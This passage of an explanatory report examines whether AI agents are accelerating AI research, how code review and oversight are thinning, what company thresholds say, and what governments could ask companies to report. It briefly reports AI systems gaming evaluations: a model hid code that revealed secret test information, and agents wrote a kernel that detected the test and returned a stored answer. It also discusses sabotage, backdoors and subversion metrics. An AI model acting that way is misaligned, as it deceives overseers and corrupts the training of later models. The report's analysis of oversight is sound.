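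Cunningham and colleagues also outline a way to estimate the loop's strength from spending. If companies divide their money sensibly, an input's share of research spending measures how strongly research depends on it. An older study from Epoch suggests that one index point is equivalent to about 15–30% more computation for running agents. The research effort gained per point is then that percentage multiplied by agents' share of research spending. If agents received a tenth of the budget, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. Even at the top of the range, agents would need about half the budget for each point to add 15%.

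No company has published that share, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. But if total research inputs now grow faster than threefold a year and efficiency doesn't keep up, the return to research is falling, which weakens the loop. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team call their numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

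### Anthropic's acceleration and Epoch's steady trend

Naam also argues that measured progress shows no visible acceleration. Epoch's index, which covers all the leading developers, supports him. Todd notes that Epoch dates the start of the current, faster trend to early 2024, before coding agents were very useful, and that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on that trend. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores rose about twice as fast after October 2025 suggests acceleration, but it covers one company and relies on that company's own index.

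Both observations can be correct. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so it could speed up for a while without advancing the industry's frontier. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Feedback could speed up progress on the narrow ones first, because programs can check the results. In that case, Anthropic's index, which probably gives more weight to programming, would rise sooner than Epoch's.

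The size of Anthropic's acceleration also makes it unlikely that better infrastructure is the main direct cause. If Epoch's relationship between computation and score applies to Anthropic's index, which is a rough assumption, the rise from about 15 to 29 points a year would require the equivalent of about 8.6 times more training computation every year. Raising MFU from 40% to 100% would provide a one-time gain of 2.5 times. Better kernels and schedulers could still have contributed indirectly by freeing computation for more experiments, but most of the acceleration probably came from better training methods and data.

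AI agents could be doing a lot of useful work even though the industry trend has stayed steady. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If progress stays constant despite this growth in inputs, each further improvement must be getting harder to find. Naam suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related argument about cost, summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model also suggests ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If spending can't keep growing this fast, progress could slow even as research agents improve.

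### Whether full automation would change the answer

The estimates so far describe agents that help people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from formulating questions to testing new models, and argues that their feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result for today, because in the standard model AI labour grows in direct proportion to efficiency only once AI can do all the work. Until then, the work that people still have to do limits how much the automated work can contribute.

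The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this change to come quickly. The Noahpinion post quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are easy to check and models went from weak to excellent within a few years. He thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. If the exponent implied by Todd's figures still held, which is doubtful for so large a change, 50 times as much labour would make progress about 4.6 times as fast. The gain would be much smaller than the increase in labour because chips would be scarce.

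Sceptics question whether success on tasks that are easy to check carries over to the rest of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot takes the low fruit, the first harvest is quick, but someone still has to reach the rest. Kernel tuning fits this model well, because fast early gains there are weak evidence of how many improvements remain or how hard they will be to find. Naam returned to the subject in October with a post on the diminishing returns of running many agents in parallel.

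The apple analogy also suggests why short-term trends could mislead. A new model that can reach a little higher finds more easy improvements, and progress speeds up until it has used them up. Cunningham and colleagues call these periods "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others. The parts it can't yet improve will then limit overall progress, much as Amdahl's law describes. A year of rapid gains could therefore be a temporary spurt or the start of a longer trend.

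Companies already have data that would help tell the difference. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how they divide computation between uses, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their research spending goes on computing instead of people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even easier measure: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, more AI labour would probably also achieve little until the company had more chips.

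## What the trend implies for oversight

As agents write more of the code at AI companies, checking it becomes a larger job. The most detailed evidence on how review changes comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized customer-support software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

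### More changes, thinner review

By April 2026, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. AI tools may not account for all of that, and the team's more cautious estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Because more developers were active too, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level.

The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each roughly doubled. They coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month before and after, while silent approvals about doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

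The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed nearly flat, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed, and the data don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

Public AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. Weighting the data by contributor removes the gap, so much of it may come from a few very active people. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been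 only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got the quickest approvals.

AI companies have even more agent work to check. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute sent the British prime minister a letter about automated AI research. According to Inc. Russia, the letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour workdays of agent work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of the work is probably routine or never used, so nobody needs to read it all, but someone has to decide which parts matter.

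### Why training code needs special care

Customers complain when customer-support software breaks, but a numerical error in training code can go unnoticed because the run continues, the model still improves, and nobody knows how good it would have been without the error. Z.ai's agent found a fault of this kind in a public attention library, where small rounding errors built up over long texts.

Such an error affects every model trained with the faulty code. If one of those models generates training data for a later model, some of the damage may carry over even after engineers fix the code. Repairing a finished model may require repeating weeks of training, whereas the customer-support company can often reverse a bad change in minutes.

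An error small enough to pass a test can still outweigh the speedup that comes with it. In three of RSIBench-Infra's four training tasks, the evaluator accepts a change if the loss stays within 2% of the original. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to training computation raised to the power of −0.05. At that rate, making up for a loss that is 2% too high takes 1.02^20, or about 1.49, times as much computation. GPT-6 Astra's median speedup on the benchmark was 1.33 times. A change that made training that much faster but used up the whole tolerance would therefore take longer to reach the original loss. The tolerance is still reasonable for a short test, in which random variation matters more, but a company would need a stricter check before using the change in a large run.

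Training code can also change how a model behaves. If an agent edits the program that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning and accidentally lets some cheating through, the model learns to cheat. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max wrote rules to detect reward hacking during reinforcement learning, so mistakes in those rules could affect the model being trained.

An agent could also make a harmful change on purpose. Chan and colleagues list sabotaged experiments, hidden backdoors and manipulated test results among the possibilities. None of the infrastructure cases published by Google, Meta, Z.ai, MiniMax, OpenAI or Anthropic includes deliberate sabotage of training code. But in its submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about secret tests, so reviewers can't assume that the description of a change is complete.

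The AI Security Institute says in its primer that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. When that work is infrastructure code, they exert this influence through ordinary pull requests.

### What tests catch

One could reply that infrastructure code needs human review less than any other part of AI research, because engineers can check a new kernel against the old one. Testing whether a research idea is good or whether a model is honest is much harder, so kernels are a sensible place to start if agents are going to work unsupervised anywhere.

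The reply is strongest when engineers also restrict what an agent may change, as Google did with Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernel, or have experts confirm the final version, as it did with the attention kernel.

Most infrastructure code is harder to test than a kernel, whose output can be compared with that of a trusted version. A program that decides when to restart a failed run has no such reference. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together or when two transfers overlap. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

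Ordinary tests are also poor at finding deliberate sabotage. They show how code behaves only on the tested inputs, and a saboteur could write a harmful change that takes effect only on others. Luo and colleagues' agents produced a non-malicious example of this problem, a kernel that detected the test's memory addresses and returned a stored answer.

More code also requires better tests. Suppose review and tests together miss 10% of serious faults. If the number of changes rises 3.1-fold and the share with serious faults stays the same, the checks can miss no more than 3.2% of them if the number of undetected faults is not to grow.

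AI reviewers can help, but how much depends on whether they work alongside human reviewers or replace them. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents. If a human reviewer caught 60% of similar bugs (an invented figure) and the two made independent mistakes, together they would miss about 27%, compared with about 67% for the AI reviewer alone. At the customer-support company, automated review partly replaced human review.

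The easiest precaution is to match the amount of review to the damage a change could do. A script that draws a chart needs little review, while a change to the optimiser, the training data or the reward program should have a human reviewer who understands it and did not ask the agent to write it. That reviewer also needs enough time, which can be scarce, as the doubled workload in He and colleagues' study suggests.

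### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules on what to do if their models become able to speed up or automate AI research. The companies change the wording often, so the date of each version matters.

According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said in March 2025 that a model would need stronger security before release if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much. The company calls the second threshold "dramatic acceleration". When Anthropic introduced it in 2024, it meant roughly making two years of progress in one, based on the average rate between 2018 and 2024.

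OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High", which requires stronger security, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months in a row it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had defined adequate safeguards.

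Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has separate levels for AI that accelerates AI development and AI that automates it. The first applies when AI has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when AI can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost. Both levels call for better protection of the model's weights against theft, with stricter protection at the second.

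None of the three companies appears to have declared that it has reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI's position looks increasingly hard to defend, although the definitions allow it. The company has announced an automated research intern but still rates GPT-6 Astra below "High" in self-improvement, partly because of the debugging test. An assistant can do worse than a strong mid-career engineer on such a test and still do a great deal of work, so figures on actual use would be more informative than another benchmark.

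The infrastructure gains would barely count on any of these scales. Google could save another 1% of Gemini's training time every month without coming close to doubling the pace of progress. The precautions also mainly address stolen weights and models about to be released, while a faulty training change causes harm before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

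### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her comment, quoted by thezvi, is based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. According to The Indian Express, the report found that Anthropic had made about two years of historical progress within a year. This closely resembles the 2024 definition of the threshold.

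Whether she is right depends partly on what counts toward the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, as in Anthropic's estimate of "not yet 2", the company is still below the threshold on METR's central figures. If the whole increase in pace counts, the company is at or just above the threshold.

The choice of baseline favours Cotra. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, when Epoch's industry-wide index was already rising faster than before. Twice the 2024–2025 pace would therefore probably be more than twice the 2018–2024 average. But the original definition concerned training computation and algorithmic efficiency, not points on a capability index, so even this comparison is uncertain.

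The threshold itself is part of the difficulty. Because a speedup of 2 falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a company could reasonably report itself below the threshold long after crossing it. It would help to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. For example, Anthropic could take the precautions as soon as it can no longer show that the speedup is below 2. This would sometimes impose precautions too early, but they would mostly consist of tighter security, which seems tolerable for a company that expects the threshold to matter soon.

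The person who has to apply the policy works for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the company's redactions, is also its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic's report on its progress would explain how the company measures up to the policy and describe new steps on safety and security.

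### What METR found in the risk reports

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Besides the faults in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research while people were still involved.

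METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, it had evidence that the February report lacked, including its own tests of the model and several months of use without public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

A company can reach a correct conclusion from weak evidence. That did little harm with Opus 4.6, but the same method could falsely reassure people about a stronger model. METR sent the findings of its review to Anthropic and expected the company to revise the public report.

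When METR reviewed the August report, it could compare the public version with a private one and with other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed access to the private version to see that it was less definite than the public one.

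Anthropic withholds details to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping others go faster. These reasons hardly apply to disclosing how uncertain the company is about its own threshold, since that would hardly help a competitor. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. The effect on its incentives is hard to predict, since rapid progress might attract investors and an official warning might worry them, but either possibility is a reason to have someone outside the company check the numbers.

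### What governments could ask for

Governments have an interest in this information even if no company has crossed a threshold. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if progress speeds up, governments may not recognise a new threat, such as AI help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to respond. The AI Security Institute adds that progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures. The institute's letter explains that companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A law that requires a safety report only at release would not cover this internal use.

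Chan and colleagues define a useful measure, the "oversight gap", as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. More code, more errors and higher stakes increase the need. Fewer researchers, less familiarity with the code and time pressure reduce how much oversight people can provide. By this definition, the customer-support company's gap may have grown even though its revert rate stayed flat.

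Their paper proposes 14 metrics. Five of them could show whether oversight is keeping up:

| Metric | What the company would report | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much AI systems influence research priorities, training runs and releases | Staff may not notice how much they rely on AI advice |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take without human approval | Approval may be a formality |
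| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and how seriously | A company that looks harder will find more |
| Oversight retrospectives | How often AI-generated work proved defective at each level of review | Reviewers may concentrate on the riskiest work |
| Sabotage tests | How often the company's checks catch an AI system that was told to cause harm | A system acting without such instructions may behave differently |

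Of the oversight metrics, retrospectives would be the most useful for infrastructure code. Suppose 2% of unreviewed changes to training software later prove defective, compared with 1% of reviewed ones. Review would appear to halve the defect rate, but if people mainly reviewed the difficult changes, its real effect would be larger. A company could check this by sending a random sample of routine changes for careful review. Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take the most effort of these metrics, because the company has to track each piece of work from its creation to any later fault.

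Any company that keeps its code in an ordinary repository could easily calculate the figures that He et al. used, such as the share of changes with a human review and the share with a written comment. A government could request separate figures for training code, serving code and evaluation code. These wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the code, but a rapid fall in review of training code would be worth investigating.

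Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and its share of research spending. Companies could then disclose figures that they wouldn't publish. The paper also suggests releasing industry-wide totals, which would protect secrets but could conceal one company's problem. If four companies each had two incidents and a fifth had 40, readers would see only a total of 48, or an average of 9.6 per company.

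The British government wants openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and independent checks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure agreement on these principles during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The AI Security Institute isn't asking for mandatory rules for now. Inc. Russia reports that the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research and managing risks.

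In the United States, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also propose more transparency about automated AI research and more government capacity to understand it. They look for measures that would impose little burden even if the feared acceleration never comes. Confidential reporting of a few existing figures meets this criterion well. Voluntary standards are quicker to introduce, but companies with a lot to hide have little reason to follow them, so reporting would eventually have to be compulsory for governments to rely on it.

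### The same tools speed up safety research

The tools that widen the oversight gap can also help close it. An agent that writes kernels can write software to monitor other agents, and cheaper serving lowers the cost of running that software all day. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs of their work and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people. If agents take over routine coding, researchers also have more time to supervise.

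Developers could spend the time these tools save on safety work, but they could equally spend it on making models more capable. Anthropic cancelled the part of METR's investigation that would have examined this choice. The existence of good safety tools is therefore weak evidence of how developers divide their time between the two.

Safety research may also gain less than capabilities research from the same tools, because safety is harder to measure than a kernel's speed, particularly if a model hides bad behaviour. Suppose AI makes some tasks ten times as fast, and these tasks take 60% of the time in capabilities research but 30% in safety research. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research becomes about 2.2 times as fast and safety research about 1.4 times, so safety research falls behind even though both speed up. These shares are invented, and better automated safety tests could reverse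 them.

Time is another constraint. If a company needs three months to test a model and release its safeguards, and the interval between models shrinks from six months to three, it has no spare time. Agents can run more tests in parallel, but some risks only become apparent after people have used a model for a while. METR relied partly on such experience when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6.

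The AI Security Institute isn't confident that safety research is keeping up. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute says current techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for much more capable systems. It forecasts that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, but calls this forecast highly uncertain.

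Fist and colleagues suggest redirecting the speedup if it becomes dangerous. Governments would define thresholds for automated research in advance. They would give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The plan depends on knowing when a threshold has been crossed, and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how hard that can be even with access to the company's data.
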